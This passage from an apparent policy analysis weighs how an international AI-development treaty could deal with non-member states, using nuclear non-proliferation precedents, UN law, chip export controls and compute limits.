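In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the suppliers exempted India from the rule on full inspections. India had agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, admit inspectors to the civilian ones and continue its voluntary halt to testing. It kept its weapons and did not sign the treaty. The suppliers gained inspections they had lacked for decades, but they showed other outsiders that a country could stay outside the treaty, build the bomb and eventually trade again. Pakistan asked for similar treatment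 but did not get it.

### Objections to coercion

A treaty does not bind a state that never consented to it, so members have no right to enforce its limits on outsiders. Much of what members might do doesn't require that right. For example, countries are generally free to decide which advanced chips they export and which models their own agencies buy. The UN Charter, however, forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues rely on that article to justify acting before superintelligence exists, but few lawyers would call a training run an armed attack.

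The Security Council offers a firmer basis, because its binding decisions apply to every UN member. It imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, even though the country had announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council could impose similar sanctions on a small state that refused to join an AI agreement, but China and the United States could each veto any against themselves.

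The risk of escalation also depends on the target. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer virus, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had no nuclear weapons. Nobody bombed the nuclear programmes of India, Pakistan or Israel, which never joined. Attacking a Chinese data centre would mean attacking a nuclear power, which could easily be more dangerous than the model the attack was meant to prevent.

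Chip controls also encourage outsiders to make their own chips. The House select committee on China says that Beijing wants control of everything AI depends on, from chips to applications. American controls have probably strengthened that aim, and they will become less effective as Chinese chips improve. But Moonshot was still looking for Nvidia chips in Europe in November 2026, four years after the first controls, so domestic chips evidently did not yet meet its needs. Members can prolong this dependence on foreign chips by also restricting chip-making equipment, but they can expect to gain years rather than a permanent advantage.

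Gains in training efficiency are a more serious problem for any fixed limit. If the compute needed for training falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, members would have to shrink MIRI's limit of 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. After four years the limit would be a fifth of an H100, which is within the range of a home computer. This is why the draft bans research into more efficient training. Members might enforce such a ban at home, but outsiders could still do the research and publish it.

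Denying chips to an outsider cannot undo the release of weights it has already published, but it can hinder the outsider's next model, which still needs a training run. A shortage of chips also makes it harder to run a model as large as K3 for many users. But the shortage is one reason Chinese companies publish weights, so by cutting off rented chips the United States may encourage the kind of release that members most want to prevent.

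McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that safety agreements will never bind illiberal states, and that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons because inspectors would need deep access to valuable commercial systems. They conclude that the United States should avoid binding limits and stay ahead. But outsiders are not always illiberal. India, for example, is a democracy. MIRI's draft partly answers the monitoring objection, since large clusters of chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count. However, its inspectors would also have to examine the code and data for medium-sized training runs.

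Finally, coercion can drive away China, the country whose membership matters most. The current American controls do not depend on whether China accepts any limits on AI, so China would still face them if its government slowed its developers. MIRI's draft at least offers chips to any country that joins and accepts monitoring.

Members could reduce the damage by stating which restrictions they would relax in return for which verified steps. For example, they could let Chinese companies rent more computing power in monitored data centres if those companies admitted outside evaluators. An outsider might respond by holding out for better terms. India waited 34 years for its exemption, and that wait should discourage most outsiders from doing the same. But China has more to bargain with and could expect an offer much sooner.
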